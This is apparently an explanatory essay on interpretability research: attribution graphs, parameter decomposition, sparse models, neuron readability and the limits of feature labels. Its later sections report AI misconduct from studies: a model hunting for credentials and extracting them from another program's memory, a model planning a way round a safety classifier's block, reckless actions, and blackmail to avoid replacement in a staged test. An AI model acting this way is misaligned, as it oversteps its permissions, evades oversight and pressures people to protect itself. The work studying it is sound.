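Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features excited Texas features, features for the word "capital" excited features for saying a capital, and both routes led to "Austin". The researchers tested the parts separately:

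| Change in the original model | Result | Step it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress Dallas | Texas weakens, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals | Dallas determines which state |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and Texas barely changes | The kind of answer follows a separate route |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital | This group makes the answer a capital |
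| Replace Texas with California | The model answers "Sacramento" | The state determines which capital |

The last test is the strongest because it requires predicting a specific new answer. The California features came from the graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas.

The graph also had edges directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a learned association and a two-step route at the same time. Whether it "really" reasons in two steps depends on how much each route contributes, which could differ from one question to the next.

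### Adding 36 and 59

The same method gives a more detailed account of arithmetic. For 36 + 59, the graph contained two main routes. One used the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate that the sum was near 92. The other used their last digits, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 indicated that the sum ended in 5. Combining the two results gave 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

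The model needs the intermediate feature for 6 and 9 because it can't identify a sum in a single step. Before the JumpReLU, a feature's response to *a* + *b* is the sum of one contribution from each number, *u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*). Its responses to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as its responses to 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature active on both of the first two sums must also be active on at least one of the others, so no single step can pick out exactly the sums equal to 5, and the model first needs something like a memorised addition table.

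When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the whole last-digit route weakened, but the size route stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98. The tens digit survived, which supports the claim that the two routes are separate. Suppressing the approximate sizes weakened the size route and did not affect the last-digit route. Suppressing the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the answer of 98 is only weak evidence that the model computed 9 + 9 instead of 6 + 9.

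When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is the method schools teach, but the graph shows a different computation.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the couplet about a carrot and a rabbit. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, and changing them altered the ending only when the change was made at that position. Across 25 other poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the line end with the inserted word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned the ending, or the transcoder may have failed to capture the plan.

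### Coverage and labour

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the explanations captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The estimate is their own judgement about prompts they chose, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's overall behaviour they understand. They also warn that finding nothing suspicious in a graph would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

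Ameisen and colleagues tested how well graphs predict the effects of interventions. Across 20 prompts, a feature's calculated influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. They also made the same small changes in the original model and in its corrected stand-in. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers, so a graph is more reliable for short causal chains than for long ones. Larger dictionaries did no better on this second test and sometimes did slightly worse.

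Reading a graph also takes time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained reader can usually understand the overall structure of a graph in one to two hours, and that validation takes longer. Each graph typically explains one output token, so reading a graph for every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours at that rate.

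Training the transcoder takes a lot of compute but only has to be done once. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it would take about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter one. The larger model's transcoder would have more features and be trained on more text.

### Why the model attends where it does

Frozen attention patterns cause some of the failures. Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. Similarly, when the model had to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B beside 1945, but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer.

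In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) broke the attention scores themselves into contributions from features. A head's score depends on the activation at the position doing the attending and the one at the position it might attend to. If features with directions *pᵢ* and *qⱼ* are active there with strengths *aᵢ* and *bⱼ*, then

score = sum over all pairs of *aᵢbⱼ*(*pᵢ* · *Wqⱼ*) + constant and error terms

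where *W* is a matrix fixed by the head's weights. With 200 active features at each position, one head's score has 40,000 such pairs. In practice, the researchers examine the largest ones for the heads that carry the most important edges.

For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads matched features at the second "Aunt" with features at "Sally" that represent names of aunts and uncles. Weakening the "Sally" features in these heads made the model suggest generic aunts' names instead. On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to a "correct answer" feature near 1945, and moving this feature to another option changed the model's choice. This extends the Chinchilla study, which found heads that select the right letter but not how the model marks an answer as right. But when Kamath and colleagues tried to trace where the "correct answer" feature came from, error terms hid the inputs from other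 positions.

The method also showed that, when the model was asked questions such as whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended to "banana" if the stated colour fitted and others if it didn't. Changing yellow to red in the inputs to these heads flipped the answer from yes to no. Unexpectedly, the model showed no clear sign of recalling a banana's colour and comparing it with the one given.

To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs instead of transcoders at every layer, which gave up linear effects through the MLPs. Their method also explains each position's score but doesn't automatically show why a competing position received less attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, presented at ICML 2026, instead splits the space in which a head compares positions into a few interpretable parts, so researchers don't have to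 begin with a long list of feature pairs.

### What error terms hide

An error term can affect features in the graph but has no incoming edges, so any trace that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues describe a malware request disguised with irregular capitals and misspellings. Claude refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders reconstruct unusual text poorly, a serious weakness for safety work, where unusual inputs are often the ones that matter.

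A standard graph shows only active features, so it can also miss causes that involve a feature being inactive. For example, Claude Haiku 3.5 has features for being unable to answer. These are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. When the model invents an answer about a name it recognises, it may do so because these features were off. Researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

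### Faster graphs and slower readers

In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for making attribution graphs of open models, and researchers have since applied the approach more widely. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that calculating a graph of the 7,500 most influential features takes seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. These graphs still hold the attention patterns fixed. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses graphs to trace which earlier features produce the signal that a linear probe detects. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to a Gemma model that processes images, but human experts still have to derive the final circuit from each graph.

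Interpreting the graph is therefore now a bigger bottleneck than calculating it, at least once someone has trained the transcoders. The post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, which followed several days of annotating activations by hand, tries to reduce this work. It tests a graph's features on prompts that keep the same concepts but vary the context, then uses the resulting patterns to group and label the features. The method is promising, but automated labels can repeat human mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues at first misread the feature for adding 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, because the two look alike in ordinary text. They noticed the mistake only because arithmetic let them test every combination.

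An account of circuits research by several groups on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, argues that existing tools, though imperfect, can answer many important questions. That seems right for questions about a specific suspicious output, such as why Opus 4.6 reported 491 after its tool returned 492. It is less clear whether such answers, taken together, explain the model as a whole.

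### From one prompt to the whole model

Some mechanisms do recur, so an explanation of one behaviour can help explain another. The feature for adding 6 and 9 in simple sums was also active in a context that doesn't look like arithmetic, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* where the model had to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

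The same feature can be active on two prompts without being part of the same circuit. When the model gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the shared groups were active on all three prompts, but only 10 of those survived pruning in all three graphs. Different features may also do the same job in different contexts, which makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show one mechanism or two. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude Haiku 3.5 completed with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

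An alternative is to calculate connections that don't depend on a prompt, by multiplying the directions one feature writes by the direction another reads. However, millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs have large connections by accident. Even among the strongest positive connections in the small research model, a significant share joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. These connections probably don't affect the model's behaviour.

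Weighting connections by how often the features are active together removes many of these accidental links, but it also hides cases where one feature consistently prevents another from activating. Restricting the analysis to one subject works better. On two-digit addition, most connections made sense, and the researchers could map how approximate sizes and last digits combine across all 10,000 problems. Addition is unusually easy to map because they could list every input. For most of what a language model does, they have to work from a sample of prompts, and a new prompt may depend on features or attention patterns absent from all the earlier graphs. Other researchers are trying to avoid this dependence on sampled prompts by breaking the model's weights into interpretable parts.

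## Explaining the weights themselves

Activations exist only for inputs that someone has run through the model. The weights are the same for every input, so an explanation of the weights would also cover inputs nobody has tried. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a rare phrase. If the researchers' sample of text doesn't contain the phrase, the activations they record won't show this behaviour, and a transcoder trained on the sample is unlikely to learn it. But something in the model's weights must still cause the behaviour.

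Transcoders also have many more units than the MLPs they replace and compute a different kind of function. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that this makes it hard to predict how well a transcoder's explanation will hold for other kinds of text, or to use it to make a precise change to the model. The group, half of whom work at Goodfire, proposes instead to split the weights into parts that researchers can understand separately, an approach called parameter decomposition.

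### Splitting a matrix into pieces

Imagine a small weight matrix that turns countries into capitals. It has to turn the direction for France, (0.6, 0.8), into the direction for Paris, (1, 1), and the direction for Japan, (−0.8, 0.6), into the direction for Tokyo, (1, −1). The matrix in the last row does both:

| Piece | Reads | Writes | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France to Paris | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 1) | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 |
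| Japan to Tokyo | (−0.8, 0.6) | (1, −1) | −0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Sum (the matrix) | | | −0.2, 1.4 | 1.4, 0.2 |

The full matrix is the sum of two simpler matrices, one for France and one for Japan, and each of its four numbers depends on both. Each simpler matrix responds to one input direction and produces one output direction. When the input is France, the Japan matrix outputs zero, so removing it doesn't change the output.

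A matrix that reads one direction *v* and writes one direction *u* is called a rank-one matrix. Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum of such pieces plus a remainder Δ, which training tries to keep small:

*W* = *u₁v₁*ᵀ + *u₂v₂*ᵀ + … + Δ

There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for computations on features in superposition.

One could split the same matrix in endless other ways, for example into its left and right columns, but the model would then need both pieces for either country. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) turned the preference for the first split into a training procedure. The procedure looks for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with the model needing as few of them as possible on any one input.

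This first method used attributions, which estimate each component's influence on the output, to judge which components an input needed. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) called it impractical in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* because it took too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings. A component that covers all of a network's weights takes as much memory as the network itself, so they switched to rank-one pieces of single matrices. They also replaced attributions with a direct test, which removes pieces at random and checks whether the output changes.

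### Deciding which pieces an input needs

A second network predicts how important each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then replaces the original matrix with one in which every piece has its own strength *m*, between its importance *g* and 1:

*W′* = *m₁u₁v₁*ᵀ + *m₂u₂v₂*ᵀ + … + *m*Δ, with *g* ≤ *m* ≤ 1

A piece with importance 1 has to stay at full strength, but a piece with importance 0 can have any strength, and so can the remainder. The output should stay almost the same for every permitted combination of strengths.

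This test is much stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose one piece raises the score for "Paris" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so the weaker test would let a researcher ignore both. Removing either one alone changes the score by 3, so both count as important under the stricter test.

The stricter test also rules out decompositions that match the model without explaining anything about it. One could invent a separate piece for every training text, design it to reproduce the model's output on that text, and declare all other pieces unimportant there. This decomposition would match the model perfectly when only the important pieces are switched on, but it would fail the stricter test, where the other pieces can also be on and would spoil the output.

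There are far too many combinations to try them all. The 2025 method samples them at random. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches for the combination that changes the output most. Its loss has five terms, each with its own weighting:

loss = error under the worst combination found + error under random combinations + total importance + frequency penalty + size of the remainder

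The frequency penalty discourages pieces that are needed for many inputs. Without it, a single rank-one piece can do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a piece did one thing when its input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter transformer they had trained on ordinary text. They split the 24 weight matrices other than the embedding and unembedding. The decomposition allowed for 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 needed per token.

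They then measured how well the model predicted text when they ran it on the pieces without the remainder. The last column uses the measure that made GPT-4's sparse autoencoder look poor, which is the share of the original model's training compute that would give the same loss:

| What runs | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
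| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

If the importance values were right, the last two rows would match the second, but removing supposedly unimportant pieces makes the model lose a good deal of what it learned. The result still compares well with the SAE for GPT-4, which recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer, because here the pieces replace every layer. But GPT-4 is vastly larger, and the measure depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

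The decomposition held up less well against deliberate attack. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the difference between the two models' predictions (measured by KL divergence) was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Setting every weight matrix to zero gives 67, so a longer search can severely damage the model by changing only pieces marked as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition should withstand every possible attack, but it is unclear how much it should withstand.

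They also compared the pieces with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. For a given number of active units, the pieces damaged the model's predictions less, under all three ways of counting units. However, they had trained the pieces to preserve the model's output and the transcoders to reproduce activations at each layer. When they trained and tested both kinds on a range of matching objectives, the pieces were no longer clearly better, though the transcoders did worse on objectives they hadn't been trained on. The two were about equally easy to interpret, as long as the researchers ignored pieces with importance below 0.1.

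The clearest advantage over transcoders was in feature splitting. Larger transcoder dictionaries used nearly all their extra entries. But when the researchers varied the maximum number of pieces eightfold, the number in regular use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. This suggests that the number of pieces in use reflects something about the model, whereas the size of a transcoder's dictionary is largely the researcher's choice.

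The method still depends on sampled text, because the importance values come from running the model on it. The weights responsible for the model's response to the rare phrase would not be needed on any sampled text, so nothing in training would give them a piece of their own. They might end up in the remainder, or in a piece whose label describes something else. A decomposition accounts for every weight, so a researcher at least knows where to look for what is missing, but would need to analyse the leftover weights further to find out what they do on untested inputs.

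### Six pieces or 150

Parameter decomposition treats attention layers like any other weights, so it can help explain why a model attends where it does. In the four-layer model, most attention pieces were spread over several heads, which suggests that single heads are often the wrong unit to study. In the second layer, a head's attention score is a sum over 720 pairs, few enough to examine one by one. Each pair combines one of 15 query pieces, which read the position doing the attending, with one of 48 key pieces, which read the position it might attend to.

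One of these pairs links forms of the verb "to be" with an earlier "it", as in "it is". The weights implement this rule crudely, since the pair often contributes to attention even when the "it" is in an unrelated earlier sentence.

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced whole computations. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that still produces "her" with everything else removed, and found six. Four carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost", through attention in the last layer. The other two detect the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. Removing the last of the four from the full model changed its top prediction to "his".

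With only the six pieces, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. It is suspicious when an explanation predicts the answer better than the full model does, and this one had left out the parts of the model that favour other words. The researchers also searched for a harmful combination of the supposedly irrelevant pieces and found one that lowered the probability to below 0.0005. A graph they built to withstand such searches contained 150 pieces, and a search could still lower the probability to 0.443.

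They think the same problem affects much of the published research on circuits, since most of it tests whether a circuit works with everything else removed. The six pieces form a real route through the model, but they are a small part of what determines the prediction, and the researchers didn't try to understand the other 144.

In a separate test, they edited the weights by hand. They chose a piece that is active almost only on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed its write direction to the one for the letter "o" so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. This worked, but a small correction trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. They had also picked emoticons because a few pieces seemed to handle only emoticons.

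An attribution graph made from these pieces, like one made from transcoder features, shows only how strongly one part influenced another on one prompt. It is not enough to compute the model's output. A full explanation of the weights would also have to describe how the pieces interact through nonlinear functions on any input, and Bushnaq and colleagues have done only preliminary work on this so far. They believe the method is more or less ready for larger models.

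### Networks trained with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for a model to spread one computation over thousands of neurons.

To extract a circuit for a simple task on Python code, the researchers searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task with every other node fixed at its average value. The nodes are neurons, attention channels and single numbers in the residual stream. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss.

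In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit that does this is small enough to draw by hand. One neuron in the first layer responds to any quotation mark, and a second distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type to the end of the string.

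The researchers also did the reverse test, removing the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the network intact. Performance collapsed, so the model depends on these nodes. Neither test rules out the problem with the princess circuit, where parts outside the circuit also affected the prediction. But in a network with so few connections, there are fewer ways for that to happen.

Weight-sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, so no one is likely to build a frontier model this way soon. Like models trained around named concepts, weight-sparse models also don't explain the models people already use.

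To get around this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. At each layer, linear maps called bridges translate between the two models' activations. Training penalises poor text predictions when a computation runs through some layers of each model. A researcher could then study a behaviour in the sparse model and test the explanation in the dense one. As with transcoders, closely matching outputs wouldn't prove that both models compute the answer in the same way.

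Later work has examined single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models such as the 70-million-parameter Pythia. In a dense model, the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. Parameter decomposition tries to solve this problem, so the two lines of research may eventually merge.

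### Whether neurons were readable all along

Both approaches assume that ordinary networks are tangled. Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that they mostly aren't, and that researchers can study neurons directly. An MLP neuron reads its input through fixed weights and writes along one fixed direction, so it already resembles a component of a decomposition.

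Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped establish the opposite view. While studying the image model InceptionV1, he and a colleague found a circuit that seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons, and they took it as an example of superposition. He now thinks they misread it. He blames the model's illegible late layers on its flawed architecture and on weak interpretability tools. In a model with a better architecture but the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the last layer's neurons, compared with almost none before.

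He also trained versions that differed 300-fold in size. If networks use superposition when they run short of space, the smallest should have had the most neurons that each respond to unrelated things. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general, while larger models had neurons for particular kinds of car. This seriously challenges the standard account of image models, though language models have to represent many more concepts.

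For language models, the essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in this model can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". This history explains the combination, but someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would not have predicted "do it yourself".

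According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work during talks with Goodfire.

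A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the claim on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations raised the model's loss by 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was removed, substituting activations estimated from its description undid up to 73% of the damage that the researchers thought could be repaired.

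Distinguishing the passages that most activate a neuron from random text is an easy test. Even an overly broad description can pass it, as the label "stop" showed for SAE latents. The estimates are a better test, but they worked only where the neuron was strongly active. The 2.9% rise in loss may also matter more than it seems, as small increases did for GPT-4's SAE. The paper shows that many neurons are much easier to describe than researchers had assumed, but not that such descriptions together explain the model.

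The sparsity result came from a single model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore sparser in proportion, but explaining what they do on a single token involves many more neurons.

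Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks as part of a research programme at Anthropic. Neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods. Comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that finetuning had added. These results are good evidence that neurons are useful, whether or not 90% of them have a single function.

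### A language model that edits weights

Language models may be able to read weights for people. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave the weights of small neural networks to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model. In one test, it read the 17,253 weights of a network that played a simple computer game and correctly identified the game as Breakout, without running any code. It also wrote small game-playing networks from scratch that beat networks trained for 100 million steps.

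In the result that attracted the most attention, the researchers asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model, better at mathematics without training it. Astra traced the model's known tendency to get stuck in repetitive reasoning to the model's weights, and edited 0.016% of them, or roughly 130,000 numbers. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Its score on an instruction-following test tripled, although the researchers had not asked Astra to improve that.

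The edit repaired a fault and taught the model little or no mathematics. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the original model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens on 93% of the problems, while the edited model did so on 33.1%. In an independent rerun, the unedited model scored 44–52% with its long reasoning mode off, the default.

In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argues that a skilled human researcher could have done all of this. The game-playing networks' inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and a few lines of code show which squares of the board each network's first layer responds to most. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got a much smaller model to do the game task. He also reports software developer Matthew Honnibal's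 complaint that the paper misleads readers by mixing what Astra can do unaided with what it can do by running code. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praises the release of complete logs but finds the eight experiments uneven, because some cover thousands of trials and others rest on three or four correct answers.

The Qwen edit is evidence that an AI system can sometimes trace a specific fault to particular weights and test its diagnosis by changing them. That requires much less than describing everything the weights do. Astra also tried this approach on Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely gets stuck in loops, and its edits raised the model's mathematics score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

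## Why knowing a model's features does not settle what it will do

GPT-6 Astra traced a fault in Qwen to particular weights, but people already knew that the fault existed. Developers would also like to predict faults that no one has seen yet. Suppose an auditor finds a feature labelled "deception", sees that it stays inactive while a model answers a thousand test questions, and concludes that the model won't deceive its users. This conclusion depends on four premises:

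1. The feature means what its label says.
2. The feature causes the behaviour.
3. The auditor's account leaves out nothing that could decide the outcome.
4. All of this stays true on inputs the auditor hasn't tried.

Researchers can test these premises by changing a feature and watching what the model does. The premises held up fairly well in one study, but in several others, a feature with a sensible label had an effect that the label didn't suggest.

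### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Claude Haiku 3.5 sometimes answers a multiple-choice question correctly on its own but picks the wrong option if the user first says they plan to use the answer to do harm. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (November 2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic wrote 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement of harmful intent. The model answered all of them correctly without the statement and 48.1% correctly with it.

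Even with the harmful context, a feature for correct answers was more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the context usually had not changed which answer the model represented as true. But the attention heads that normally select the right option often attended to the wrong one. Something was therefore interfering with the heads themselves. If a later layer had only reversed their choice, they would still have attended mostly to the right option.

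The researchers traced the interference to a single feature. They called it "refuse and redirect" because, in ordinary conversations, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers a safer alternative. Steering against this feature raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 87% of the accuracy the model had lost. Changing only the feature's influence on what some middle-layer heads attended to worked equally well.

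They expected the feature to act against the correct-answer feature, but the two barely interacted. Instead, it lowered attention to options on which features for detecting harm were active. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Some invented numbers show how it can change the answer without changing what the model represents as true:

| Contribution to the attention score | Right option | Wrong option |
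|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3 | 1 |
| Harm detection combined with refusal | −2.5 | −0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Total without the refusal feature | 3 | 1 |

This is a good explanation because it rules out two plausible rivals and led to an intervention that mostly restored the original behaviour. The accuracy of 48.1% is also close to chance, which fits better with the two options ending up with similar scores than with the model reliably picking the wrong one.

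However, the setting was very narrow. The researchers already knew about the behaviour and the right answers, each response was a single letter, and they found and tested the feature on the same questions. They saw similar interactions when users listed medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice, but did not run a comparable test of how much these interactions explained. Before post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), the model scored 100% even with the harmful statements, and the researchers don't know how post-training produced the effect.

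### Two features for green

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose scores it raises. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, May 2026) describes two features that both kinds of evidence linked to the colour green. Both were active when the model was asked for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

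The two features differed in which later features they influenced. The first fed into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The second fed into features for the codes that represent colours in web pages, which suggested that it would matter when the model was asked for such a code. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed the second feature, the model gave the code for blue instead.

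A further test used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one. The score was 0 if the right feature always came first, and random ranking would give 0.5 on average. With only the most activating texts, Opus scored 0.457. Adding the tokens each feature promotes improved the score to 0.446, and adding its connections to later features improved it to 0.355. Ranking features from the usual evidence for a label was therefore barely better than guessing. The groups were deliberately confusing, so the effects of typical features should be easier to predict, but auditors often have to choose between similar-looking features like these.

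For example, the researchers found several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 that could all reasonably be labeled "desperation", and tested them in a staged scenario where the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Strengthening one of them made the model attempt blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. Their connections suggested that the first feature was involved in acting on desperation and the others only in discussing it.

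A feature's effect can also depend on which other features are active. In an experiment by Anthropic, a model played either a preschooler or a graduate student. A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" was active in both roles, but it contributed to refusals only when combined with features for the preschooler. When the researchers asked the preschooler for the square root of 25, this feature was inactive, and switching it on made a refusal more likely. Someone who had studied only the graduate student might have concluded that the feature was unrelated to refusals.

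### A feature for risky code

In one session, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but it had no signing credentials. After the user replied, "But you did it before!", the model searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that an SAE latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout the session and peaked when the model proposed tools for reading that memory.

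The label fits opposite predictions. Suppressing the latent should make the model more careful if the latent represents an inclination to do something risky, but more reckless if it works as a warning. Anthropic's researchers tried steering in both directions, and both reduced the search for credentials. When they suppressed the latent, the model didn't consider looking in the other program and continued by ordinary means. When they amplified it, the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused.

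In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misaligned action more common, and stronger amplification made it less common. Anthropic suggests that such latents represent both the idea of the action and disapproval of it, so a little amplification makes the idea more prominent, while a lot triggers a refusal. For example, suppose amplifying a latent by *s* units pushes the model towards the action by *s* and towards refusal by 3 × ReLU(*s* − 1). The net push is 1 towards the action when *s* is 1, and 1 towards refusal when *s* is 2. A researcher who tested only one of these strengths and assumed the other had the same effect would get its direction wrong.

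To support the interpretation that the latent represents disapproval, the researchers compared it with directions for emotions. The ten most similar were all negative, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13, so the resemblance is slight. The steering results are much stronger evidence that the latent has two roles.

Without steering, the model kept searching even though the latent was active. Latents for persisting after failure and for trying a fallback method were active at the same time, and the researchers speculate that the drive to complete the task outweighed the assessment of risk. Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5, also sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while its activations represent them as transgressive. Such a representation is a useful reason to inspect a session, but it doesn't show that the model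 will hold back.

An active latent for wrongdoing doesn't show that the model represents its action as wrong. In one session, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a setting that would skip permission checks. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote this plan, and their labels alone would have suggested deliberate misconduct. But text explanations of the activations, generated by a verbalizer like those in natural language autoencoders, described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the latents tracked the fact that the model was getting around a check, without representing this as wrong.

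### Calm in two models

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that represent emotions. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, without using the word. The researchers averaged the activations over each set of stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions that accounted for most of the variation in activations on emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors represent concepts of emotions, and the researchers take no position on whether the model feels anything.

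They tested the vectors in another version of the blackmail scenario, in which the model learns that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final one recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone. Each change below was 5% of the typical length of an activation:

| Change to the activations | Blackmail rate |
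|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% |
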